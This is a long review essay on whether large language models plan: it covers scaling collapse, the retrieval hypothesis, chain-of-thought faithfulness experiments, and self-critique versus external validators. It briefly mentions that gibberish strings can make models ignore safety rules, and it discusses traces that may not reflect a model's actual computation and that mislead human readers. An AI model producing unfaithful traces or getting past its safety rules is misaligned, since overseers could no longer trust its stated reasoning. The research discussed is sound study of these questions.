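This system's success rate falls from 77% to 2% with four more disks, although it understands the puzzle and is equally reliable on every move. The collapse is sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Utsho and colleagues also define the point of collapse as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest. Any falling curve has such a point, so finding one does not show that the fall was sudden.

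Rare mistakes can't explain everything, though. If they were the only problem, the first mistake should come at about the same point in puzzles of every size. But Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10. Occasional slips also can't explain why a system that is nearly perfect over the 31 moves of one puzzle fails at the 11 moves of another. Something about the larger or less familiar problem makes each move harder.

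Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the collapse. A language model usually picks each token with some randomness, which a setting called *temperature* controls. With temperature set to zero, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. In Blocks World, randomness delayed the collapse from 4 blocks to 30. If anything, randomness helped the model, so unlucky token choices do not explain its failures.

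The opposite inference, from gradual decline to a general method, has similar problems. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports training small models on Apple's four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 and testing them at sizes 8 to 10. On Block World, the best version of one model got worse only gradually as the puzzles grew, which the researchers took as a sign that it had learned the rules rather than memorized solutions. This is plausible, because the larger puzzles were not in its training data. But when the model failed, it mostly looped back to positions it had already reached. The researchers say that it had partly learned the rules but did not choose moves based on the goal.

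The shape of the curve is therefore a poor guide to whether a model relies on recall or on a general method. A better test would compare the model with a classical planner on the same problems, or compare its performance in two domains that require the same number of moves but differ in familiarity.

Bubeck's claim that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the fault behind the Apple result is still open. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Apple tests on those models, and even the newest models that Utsho and colleagues tested are older than GPT-5.5.

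### The sceptics' dilemma

The success of the newer models raises a problem for a view the sceptics stated in 2024. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati explained why ordinary language models did so badly on their tests by saying that they continued to believe that "planning cannot be generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". Since then, models have solved hundreds of new and difficult planning tasks, and Kambhampati still describes them as doing something close to retrieval.

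If the 2024 statement is right, the new success either is not general and robust or does not come from retrieval alone. Kambhampati has three ways to respond.

Kambhampati could deny that the success is general on the grounds that all eight domains were public before the test. This keeps the 2024 statement and the retrieval hypothesis, and it commits him to predicting that models will do badly in domains that are really new. He has a weaker argument in the models' failures. The best model failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes when the names changed. But the best classical planner failed on 126 tasks, and nobody takes this to show that planners lack a general method.

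He could also accept that the success is general and say that the models no longer rely on retrieval alone. The 2024 paper suggested something like this when it called o1 an "approximate reasoner". Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so one could argue that training builds the checking into the model. That position is reasonable but hard to reconcile with his 2026 remark that there is "no extra magic" in these models. If training with a checker gives a model a method it can use on new problems, the model has the ability that the optimists attribute to it.

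Finally, he could give up the 2024 statement and say that retrieval can solve planning problems, provided that the model retrieves methods as well as answers. No score could then count against the retrieval hypothesis. But someone who remembers how to do long division and applies it to new numbers is also retrieving a method, and we'd normally say that this person can divide. If "retrieval" covers this, the sceptics and the optimists would agree about what the models do, and their dispute over the word would be merely verbal.

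The dilemma rests on one sentence in a paper about an early model, and "generally" may have been meant to include new domains from the start. But the sceptics still have to say which of the three positions they hold, and only the first leads to a prediction that the optimists would reject.

### A recipe for each domain

The choice between a general method and recall of what a model has seen leaves out the possibility that the model may have learned a separate recipe for each domain. One such recipe is to pick up every spanner before reaching the gate. Another is to unstack everything first in Blocksworld, as Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to do. A recipe like this solves problems of any size, whatever names are used, so it is much more than a stored answer, but it is useless in a different domain.

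Planning researchers have long studied such recipes, which they call generalized plans. Corrêa and colleagues took their domains from a section of the competition that lets programs practise on a domain before being tested on it, and so rewards them for learning these plans.

The table shows what one would expect of a model on each account. The entries assume that it makes occasional mistakes in long solutions.

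| Change to a familiar problem | Stored solutions | A recipe for each domain | A general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Large loss | Small loss | Small loss |
| Larger size | Large loss | Gradual loss | Gradual loss |
| New domain | Almost total loss | Almost total loss | Small loss |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on larger and disguised problems is hard to explain as recall of stored solutions, but it fits the other two accounts equally well. Only tests in a new domain can distinguish between those two.

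Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on 40,000 examples from ten competition domains. It wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains but for none in two domains it had not seen. Rewarding the model for each plan that a validator accepted halved the training it needed to reach its best performance but did not help with the two unseen domains.

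The recipe account predicts this result, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the leading models. Training on only ten domains does little to make a small model learn anything that applies to all of them. Leading models were trained on thousands of puzzles, games and programs, and they might have learned what these have in common.

Some results suggest that GPT-5 has a general method. It solved 15 Sokoban tasks with ordinary names and 7 when random strings replaced the names. Sokoban has no simple recipe, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out and the right order of pushes depends on the map. But the tasks ranged from 1 box to 78, and GPT-5 may have solved mainly the small ones, where a bit of trial and error in its reasoning trace would be enough.

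A model might also work out a recipe when it reads the description of a domain. Someone who has never seen the Spanner problem can think of the rule about picking up every spanner within a few seconds of reading it. A model that did this for domains it had never encountered would have a general ability, even if it never searched through states as a classical planner does. It would also meet the sceptics' demand for success on unfamiliar problems.

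### An experiment that would decide it

The direct test is to give the leading models domains that nobody has published. One version would go as follows:

1. A program generates new domains by combining actions, conditions and effects at random. Researchers discard those in which every problem is trivial or impossible, using a classical planner to find out.
2. They also discard any domain that is a known one under other names. Comparing the logical structure of the files would catch exact copies, and experts could look for near ones.
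3. They match each new domain with a published domain of similar difficulty, measured by the length of the shortest plan and the number of states that a planner has to explore.
4. They give both sets of domains meaningless names, so that familiar words help in neither.
5. In each domain, the problems grow from a few objects to hundreds, and every model gets several attempts at each problem. A validator checks the plans.
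6. In a separate condition, the model also receives a correct method for the domain.

The last step is to test finding a method separately from carrying it out, as Pushkin and Abbé did. If a model fails on a new domain but succeeds when given the method, it could not find one for itself. If it fails in both conditions, its problem is following the steps, and the experiment would provide no evidence about recall.

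The researchers should keep the domains secret until they have tested every model, since a model trained after publication might have seen them. They should also include domains where an early action can make the goal impossible, because steps in these problems interfere with one another. Small open models have been weak at working out which situations can ever arise, so a hidden gap is also most likely to appear in these domains.

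If Kambhampati's hypothesis is right, the models will do far worse on the new domains than on the matched published ones, even when the problems are small. If the models do about equally well on both, and their scores fall at a similar rate as problems get larger, they have a method that does not depend on having seen the domain before. The models might also solve small problems in new domains by trial and error but solve large ones only in published domains. That would support the recipe account and show that both sides are partly right.

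A sceptic could still object that any domain people can understand is made of familiar parts, such as moving things, carrying them and using them up. Researchers could respond by varying how much the new domains differ from published ones and checking whether scores fall as the difference grows. Kambhampati and Corrêa's team could agree in advance on how to measure that difference and how large a drop in scores would support each side.

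## Remaining disagreement: whether the written reasoning produces the plan

The sceptics and the optimists also need to settle the factual question of whether the contents of the steps a reasoning model writes before a correct plan cause that plan. Tests in new domains would give only indirect evidence of whether a model has a general method, by counting its correct plans. If the model used its written steps as a person uses notes, anyone could read its method in them.

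### Three claims about the text

People who argue about reasoning traces often run three claims together:

- **The text claim:** a model gives more correct answers when it writes intermediate text first.
- **The meaning claim:** the improvement depends on what the text means, so false or irrelevant text would help less.
- **The description claim:** the text describes the computation by which the network reaches its answer.

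The text claim could be true without the meaning claim if any text, regardless of its meaning, gave the network more room to compute. The meaning claim could be true without the description claim if a model used every step it wrote but also relied on a hint in the question that it never wrote down. A trace could also accurately describe how the model reached its plan without helping it do so.

*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for the faithfulness of reasoning, counts a model as faithful only if its reasoning, explanation and answer take a consistent position and changing the reasoning can change what comes after it. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model could choose an answer first and then write a consistent justification for it.

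### What each side holds

In a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues accept the text claim and think that nobody has good evidence for the other two. They leave open whether some traces are meaningful, but they think a trace may make sense to a reader only because the training data contain so many worked solutions by people. Further training that rewards only correct answers may then erode the trace's resemblance to human solutions.

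Their tentative explanation of why the text helps is a more formal version of Kambhampati's comparison with mumbling. For a task *T*, there may be some added text *A* that makes success more likely:

P(the model solves *T*, given *T* + *A*) > P(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone)

On this account, a reasoning model has learned to produce a useful *A* for each task, and *A* need not be readable. Strings of gibberish can make a model ignore its safety rules, so unreadable text can have large effects. The group's practical worry is that readable text persuades people. In one of its studies, people who could not check the answers themselves accepted more wrong ones when they also saw the trace or a summary of it.

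DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in the traces of its reasoning model R1, where the model seems to have a sudden insight. Bubeck, who says that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would, told Quanta Magazine that anyone can look at the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary, which two experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Readers can learn the argument from the summary, but not what text the model wrote while working on the proof or whether that text contributed to the result.

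### Mazes with the wrong working

The sceptics' laboratory at Arizona State University tested the meaning claim directly. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. For this planning problem, a program can check the written reasoning as well as the answer.

The working came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* scores each cell by adding the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it explores the cell with the lowest score next. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the estimate at the start is 1 + 2 = 3. The trace lists each cell with both numbers, once when the algorithm discovers it and again when it explores it.

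The team trained some networks on only mazes and correct paths. Others also got the A* trace for each maze. A third group got *swapped* traces, which A* had produced for other mazes, followed by the correct path for the maze in question. The team later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text. The table gives the share of mazes that each model solved after training on one kind of maze.

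| Model and training examples | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network, paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| New network, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| New network, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

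Of the new networks, the one trained on swapped traces did about as well as the one trained on correct traces on the first two kinds of maze, even though it never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was solving. When the team trained networks on cave-like mazes, swapped traces did much better than correct ones, scoring 89.1% against 56.2% on mazes of the same kind. Networks trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than networks trained on only one sort, which suggests that the benefit came from a consistent pattern.

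The team then applied reinforcement learning to the cave-trained network that had learned from correct traces. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is strong evidence against the description claim for that network, since more than half of its correct answers came after working that did not support them.

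The evidence against the meaning claim is weaker. The swapped traces show that a network can find paths without meaningful working, but not that a network ignores meaningful working when it has some. On the kind of maze it was trained on, the new network trained on correct traces produced a valid trace before 97.7% of its correct paths. Valmeekam and colleagues apply a strict standard, taking any figure below 100% as evidence that valid working does not reliably predict a correct answer.

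The results for Qwen3-8B partly support the other side. Valmeekam and colleagues consider them consistent with their main finding, because training on swapped traces raised the model's accuracy on the first kind of maze far above its original 1.3%. But training on paths alone raised it just as far, so the swapped traces added nothing. In the mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every correct path followed a valid trace. A solver in such mazes may have to go a long way before reaching a dead end, so one would expect correct traces to help. They did not help in the cave-like mazes, and the team warns that Qwen's original training may have included mazes.

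Kambhampati's argument about constant time per token has met the reply that a model can write more tokens for harder problems, and the mazes also test this reply. One of the new networks did write more for harder mazes of the kind it was trained on, where the length of its trace tracked the length of A*'s trace almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98). On an unfamiliar kind of maze, the correlation was 0.02. The team also gave a network 100 trivial grids with the start and goal in open space. It solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

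### Rows of dots

An older experiment removed all meaning from the text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small network to decide whether any three number pairs in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. The pairs (1, 0), (7, 3) and (2, 7) do, because their first numbers add up to 10 and so do their second numbers.

The network reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots between the question and the answer. Without the dots, it failed on long lists, even with five times as much training. Pfau and colleagues describe how the network could use its activity at each dot to add up one pair of entries and then check all the results together at the end, although a reader would see only dots.

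This shows that extra tokens can help whatever they mean, but the network needed special training to use them, including worked examples that split the puzzle into independent parts. When the examples looked more like human working, in which later steps depend on earlier results, the network did not learn to use the dots. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, commercial models of the time, did no better with the dots on ordinary questions.

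Some larger models now benefit from filler text without first being trained to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% on a task that required it to recall two facts and add them. A string of 50 counting numbers raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, another open model, from 27.3% to 35.6% on the same task. These gains are small, and the filler had to come after the question, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

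### Problems that need written steps

The dots worked because the network could add up all the pairs at the same time. Other problems consist of steps that have to happen one after another. A network has a fixed number of layers, and adding dots gives it more positions to compute at but no more layers. When it writes out a step, it can read its own intermediate result on the next forward pass and continue from there. According to theoretical work that Pfau and colleagues cite, a long enough chain of thought therefore lets a network solve some problems that it cannot solve with dots. One of these is deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of links. If the points are states and the links are actions, this means deciding whether a plan exists.

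The theory is about problems of unlimited size, so it does not contradict the result that a network could solve 30-by-30 mazes after irrelevant text. But it suggests that such mazes are too easy to test whether the meaning of the written text matters. A fair test needs problems that the model cannot solve without writing something down.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures how soon that happens. Models had to choose the right branch of a graph within a single forward pass, which meant working backwards through several links. GPT-4o discovered how to do this for only two more steps than a tiny eight-layer network. No model discovered such a strategy for more than seven steps, or applied a learned one to problems longer than eight. Larger models mainly coped with more branches, not longer ones. The paper concludes that models may have to write out their reasoning on complex tasks.

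However, a plan is itself written text, and each action a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model that follows a recipe in Blocksworld can therefore write hundreds of actions while looking only a step or two ahead. The limit on depth matters most when the right first action depends on something much later, as when pushing a box in Sokoban closes off a route that the solver will need. In such cases, a model without a reasoning trace has to choose the first action using only what it can work out in one pass.

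Even if written steps carry the results of earlier steps, those results may not be in a form that people can read. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes this as a middle position. Between forward passes, a model keeps nothing that it could not recompute from the text, so whatever it has worked out must be stored in the tokens. But the model may use the word "therefore" in a way that has little to do with its English meaning. So the paper distinguishes reasoning *tokens* from the reasoning *text* that a person reads in them.

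This position splits the meaning claim into two. The first is that the tokens carry information about the problem, and the evidence that dots cannot replace written steps supports it. The second is that the tokens carry the information an English reader would find in them, which this evidence does not settle.

### Steps that make no difference

The most quoted figure in this dispute concerns mathematics. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step of a trace affects the answer. Their method for one step goes as follows:

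1. Cut the trace off after the step, prompt the model to give its final result at once, and record its confidence in the answer that it gave after the full trace.
2. Alter the numbers in the step slightly and measure the confidence again.
3. Repeat both measurements after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps as well, so that the step has to work without their support.
4. Average the sizes of the two changes in confidence.

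Suppose altering a step lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.86 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are not. The step's score is the average drop, (0.04 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.12. The team calls steps with a score of 0.005 or less *decorative*.

In the revised version of the paper, which covers newer models, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on a standard set of mathematics problems were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron's accuracy hardly fell when the team deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and asked it to answer from the rest, but it dropped quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

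That last result supports the meaning claim because it shows that some steps matter a great deal. The highest scores support it too. In a smaller model working on competition problems, 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7, meaning that a slight change to the numbers in one of those steps moved the model's confidence by more than 70 percentage points on average.

The method probably overstates how many steps are decorative. The model has to answer straight after the step being tested, so a step that matters only through later ones will score low. If the model can barely predict the answer after the first step of a long calculation, altering that step can have little effect on its confidence. Zhao and colleagues find higher scores towards the end of traces, as one would expect if this happens. Deleting steps from a finished trace has a similar weakness. If a trace contains "17 × 24 = 408" and then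 "408 + 5 = 413", a model can answer correctly without the first line because the second contains its result. But it might never have written the second line without the first.

A better test has the model rewrite a sentence and continue to a new answer, so that later steps can change too. *Thought Anchors* (2025) did this with two open reasoning models. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences that performed calculations or recalled facts. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that intermediate calculations account for most decorative steps.

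Length may partly explain why many steps have no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared the small model Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode on and off, and found that steps that affected the answer were much more common with the mode off. Models in this study wrote dozens of steps without the thinking mode and hundreds or more with it. Even if 60% of the steps in a trace have no effect, the other 40% can still have produced the answer.

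Researchers can also change whether a model uses a step by altering the network's internal activity. Zhao and colleagues calculated the difference in internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it at steps containing an error that the model had ignored. In the most effective layer, this made a 7-billion-parameter model follow the error and get the answer wrong in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. So a model can use or ignore a step it writes, and nobody can tell which by reading the step.

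### Traces that track blocks

Most of this evidence is about mathematics or mazes. On Blocksworld, traces do look like planning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) prints a Gemini trace for a 50-block problem whose goal was to put one particular block on another. The text locates the two blocks, lists what is on top of the first, sets out a plan for clearing it and checks the plan against the starting state. But the paper notes that Google's interface returns only a summary of the trace, so the orderliness may come from the summary.

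*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) shows that such text can be misleading. On Blocksworld, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote many backtracks that returned to an earlier state as the rules allowed, but these did not bring it closer to a solution or improve its results. It solved 29.4% of the problems after training on correct solutions alone, and 50.4% after training that also included dead ends and recoveries.

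This shows that learning from meaningful backtracking helped. But of the nearly 700 cases that only the model trained this way solved, backtracks contributed to just over 11%. Most of the gain must have come from choosing better actions in the first place, which someone reading the traces would not have guessed.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied how a larger open model, QwQ-32B, adapts its internal representations of disguised names as it works on Blocksworld problems, in traces that often run to 15,000 or 20,000 tokens. Altering these representations had measurable effects. This is the kind of evidence the description claim needs, because it connects the progress of a trace to changes in the network. However, it comes from one model and one domain, and a control test with shuffled representations produced unexpected gains that the researchers could not explain.

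### What the claims mean for each criterion

The three claims matter differently to the five criteria of planning:

- **Result.** Only the text claim is relevant, and only as an explanation of the scores. Under this criterion, a model that wrote dots and then a valid plan would have planned.
- **Generality.** If a model works its plan out step by step from the rules in the prompt, one would expect it to cope with unfamiliar problems, so the meaning claim gives some reason to expect generality. The reason is not strong, since among the new maze networks irrelevant traces sometimes generalized better than correct ones.
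- **Comparison.** A trace may name two courses of action and reject one. This counts as weighing alternatives only if what the text says about them affects the choice, which is the meaning claim. If it does not, the model might still compare options inside the network, where the trace would be no guide.
- **Look-ahead.** The experiments on rhyme examined forward passes without a trace, so none of the claims affects them. A written subgoal such as "clear A first" would be look-ahead on paper if removing it changed the model's first action.
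- **Guarantee.** None of the claims helps. Even a perfectly accurate account of how a model reached its plan may be an account of a mistake.

A sceptic who rejects the description claim can therefore accept that models meet the result criterion. An optimist who cites a trace as evidence that a model weighed its options must accept at least the meaning claim.

### An edit test for plans

Researchers could settle the meaning claim for planning by editing traces. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes how to do this for tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from an intermediate text, such as a marking scheme whose item scores add up to a grade. The researchers correct a mistake in the marking scheme, or introduce a change, and check whether the model's grade changes to match.

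Researchers could test this in Blocksworld with an open model whose full traces are available, using problems that it solves with a trace but not without one. They would change a line stating where a block is, such as "D is on the table", to "D is on A" and let the model continue. If the model then unstacks D from A, or corrects the line to match the problem, its plan depends on the line's meaning. If it writes the original plan without comment, the line did not affect the plan. They should also reword lines without changing the meaning. If these edits disturbed the plan as much as the false statements did, the plan would depend on the tokens but not on their English meaning.

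This would leave the description claim open, because a model can follow a line of text while also using information that the text leaves out. Testing that claim requires looking inside the network, as the rhyme studies did. Researchers could check whether a representation of "D is on A" is active when the model chooses its next action, and whether suppressing it changes the choice. Kambhampati and colleagues have asked for evidence that traces correspond to internal computations, and a positive result in several models would supply some. Outsiders cannot run either test on the leading commercial models while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw traces.

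## Remaining disagreement: whether models can check their own plans

In a reasoning trace, a model often seems to check its plan for mistakes. This can improve the plan only if the model can tell valid plans from invalid ones and repair those that fail. The sceptics say models can't do this without help from an outside program, but Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, report large gains from self-criticism alone.

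### Is checking easier than planning?

In the three-block problem, checking the plan was much easier than finding it. The same is true of many computational problems, so one might expect a language model to be better at checking plans than at writing them.

Kambhampati thinks this expectation has no basis. In his column for Communications of the ACM, he grants that people sometimes correct their own wrong guesses but sees no reason to assume that language models can. Kambhampati and colleagues add that the difficulty of a task should make no difference to a system that answers by approximate retrieval. Such a system would criticize plans well only if its training data included corrections as well as correct solutions.

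This makes the retrieval hypothesis testable. If the hypothesis is right, a model without that kind of training should have about as much difficulty judging a plan as writing one.

### LLM-Modulo

The sceptics' alternative is *LLM-Modulo*, in which a language model proposes plans and outside programs decide whether to accept them. It works like this:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a plan.
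2. If the checking programs need the plan in another notation, the model translates it.
3. The checking programs, called critics, test the plan. Hard critics test correctness, and for problems in PDDL the standard one is a validator called VAL. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and a language model can do that job.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt. This may amount to "try again", or it may list every error or suggest a repair.
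6. The model writes another plan, and the loop repeats until a plan passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

In the three-block problem, a model might begin by moving C to the table and stacking A on B. If it then tries to pick up B, the validator reports that B is not clear at step 5. This gives the model a specific error to fix, and it may try putting B on C first.

People help write the rules for each domain and fill in missing details of each problem, but they take no part in the loop itself. This is meant to save their time and to avoid the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Similarly, a person who knows the answer and keeps prompting a model until it produces that answer may be doing the planning.

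Kambhampati and colleagues report that, with VAL as the critic, accuracy rose to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% in Logistics, but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. They also tried the method on a travel-planning test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored 0.7% with the best existing prompts. Automated critics raised performance to about six times the baseline in at most ten rounds.

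The guarantee comes entirely from the hard critics. A sound validator rejects every invalid plan, so the whole system is sound however poor the model's guesses are. It is not complete, because the validator can only accept a valid plan if the model proposes one. GPT-4 solved about 35% of small Blocksworld problems on its first attempt. If each new attempt independently had the same chance of success, 15 attempts would solve more than 99% of the problems. The actual figure was 82%, which suggests that GPT-4 kept failing on the same problems despite the validator's feedback.

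Kambhampati and colleagues recommend LLM-Modulo for the many problems that don't fit a classical planner's notation, since a classical planner uses far less compute on the problems it can handle.

### The early experiments

The group also tried the loop with a language model as the judge. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports that performance was worse than with a sound verifier, and attributes the difference to the model's poor verdicts. The model accepted many invalid plans.

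*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reported more mixed results. According to the figures Bohnet and colleagues quote, GPT-4 solved 40% of Blocksworld problems without criticism, 55% when it criticized itself and 87% with a sound verifier. In Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 4%, 0% and 8% respectively.

Self-criticism clearly hurt GPT-4 on another task, graph colouring, in which the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. It failed to recognize correct colourings it had already found and changed them into wrong ones.

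Kambhampati and colleagues concluded from this work, in a section heading of their position paper, that "LLMs cannot verify plans and thus cannot improve by self-critiquing". This was too strong for ordinary Blocksworld, where the group's own results showed that GPT-4 gained 15 percentage points by criticizing itself.

### What wrong verdicts cost

A simple calculation shows how good a model's verdicts have to be. Suppose a model writes a valid plan with probability *g*. It accepts a valid plan with probability *a* and an invalid one with probability *f*, and it keeps writing new plans until it accepts one. The odds that the accepted plan is valid are then

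*g* / (1 − *g*) × *a* / *f*

If half of its plans are valid and it accepts 95% of valid plans, the result depends on how many invalid ones it lets through:

| Share of invalid plans accepted (*f*) | Chance that the accepted plan is valid |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 0% | 100% |

In the top row, the model accepts valid and invalid plans equally often, so its checking achieves nothing. A model that accepts valid plans even slightly more often than invalid ones improves its results. But an accepted plan is certain to be valid only in the bottom row, where a sound validator belongs by design.

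### Checking one action at a time

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model first wrote a plan after seeing 16 worked examples. A second prompt gave it the rules of the domain and told it to go through the plan action by action, listing what each action requires, checking that those conditions hold and writing out the resulting state. If it judged the plan wrong, it tried again, given its earlier plans and criticisms, up to ten times. VAL scored the final plan, but the model did not receive that score.

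The table compares the model's self-critique with a version in which VAL supplied the verdicts. In the rows for three to five blocks and for Mystery Blocksworld, the model criticized each plan five times and took a majority vote.

| Problems | First plan | Self-criticism | Criticism by VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
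| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |

On the smallest Blocksworld problems, the model did almost as well judging its own plans as it did with a perfect judge. By the calculation above, a rise from 49.8% to 89.3% would require it to accept valid plans about eight times as often as invalid ones. This is a rough estimate, because the real model could also learn from its earlier failures, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that judging a plan is as difficult for a model as writing one.

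Self-criticism matched VAL on Mystery Blocksworld, but this is less impressive than it looks because VAL's verdicts didn't help much there either. If a model can seldom repair a bad plan, accepting one does little to lower its success rate.

The improvement depended heavily on the prompt. With three to seven blocks, about 56% of first plans were valid, and self-criticism raised this to 79.5%. The researchers then shortened the criticism prompt in stages:

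- Without the rules of the domain, accuracy reached 74.4%.
- Without the numbered checking steps as well, it reached 64.0%.
- When they also removed the instruction to verify each action, it reached 57.5%, which is hardly better than no criticism at all.

Differences in prompting may explain much of the conflict with the earlier findings. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini prompts from the sceptics' own studies, with the problems in English, self-criticism raised its accuracy only from 18.5% to 19.2%. When the prompts used PDDL and asked Gemini to reason step by step, self-criticism raised accuracy from 39.2% to 65.0%. The early failures therefore partly reflect how the researchers prompted the model, as well as the limits of GPT-4.

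A sceptic can rightly point out that people supplied the method, since the prompt spells out what a validator does. But the model still had to carry the method out, and no outside program corrected it. Other models besides Gemini also improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68% to 89.5% on the smallest Blocksworld problems and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, although the much smaller Gemma-2 27B did not improve in Blocksworld.

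### Judging plans without writing them

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) tested judgement separately. Its validation task, which covers 13 domains, shows a model a starting state, a goal and a sequence of actions. In the multiple-choice version, the model must decide whether the sequence contains an action that makes no sense, contains a meaningful action that the rules forbid at that point, obeys the rules but misses the goal, or is a valid plan. The forbidden action always comes last, so a model has to follow the whole sequence to find it.

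GPT-4o answered 61.5% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and 53.9% of the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. OpenAI's o1-preview got 90.0% and 63.1%. So the reasoning model was much better at yes-or-no questions about a plan, but it often failed to classify what was wrong, and a model needs that information to repair a plan.

When Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with 8 billion parameters on eight of the domains, its accuracy at validating plans in the other five rose from 46% to 80% on yes-or-no questions and from 26% to 54% on multiple choice. By contrast, a small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained to write plans produced no valid plans in domains it had not seen. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest that checking carries over to new domains more easily than planning does.

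There are other reasons to expect models to improve at checking. Huang and colleagues found that locating the first invalid step in a plan depends mostly on reasoning about single steps, the ability that grew with model size. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even a model with 1.5 billion parameters became much better at detecting errors in its reasoning after training on verification. Kambhampati and colleagues had said that self-criticism would need training on corrections, and developers can evidently provide similar training.

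There may also be a limit that training can't remove. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn to verify long plans by training only on short ones in certain classes of domain. One class contains domains in which actions never make anything false, and another covers many of the standard planning domains. In other domains, the theory gives no reason to expect a transformer to learn this. A model could therefore check plans well in every familiar domain and still fail on long plans in an unusual one.

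### When a critic approves a fatal action

Self-criticism still failed in an October 2026 experiment, though the models were older. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each 50 tasks in plain English. A hidden PDDL description determined which actions were allowed. In one condition, the models acted step by step, and a single forbidden action ended the attempt.

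In one version of this test, a second copy of the model, which saw the same history but had no tools, reviewed every action before it took effect. Forbidden actions still ended 66% of attempts on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer, and the reviewer had approved all of those actions. Its rejections also used up the models' limited turns, so 15.0% of attempts ran out of turns, up from 0.6%. No model solved more tasks with a reviewer than without one.

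The models could query the current state at any time, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. Bohnet and colleagues had models write out the state after each step, which may be why self-criticism worked better in their experiment.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tested self-criticism of complete plans, and it changed no model's success rate by more than five percentage points. This is weak evidence in the dispute, because they allowed the models to criticize only formal slips, such as unknown names. They also used only 40 solvable tasks. By their own calculation, a difference in this part of the study had to reach 25 points to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the 21-point gain that Bohnet and colleagues found for GPT-4o would not have been significant.

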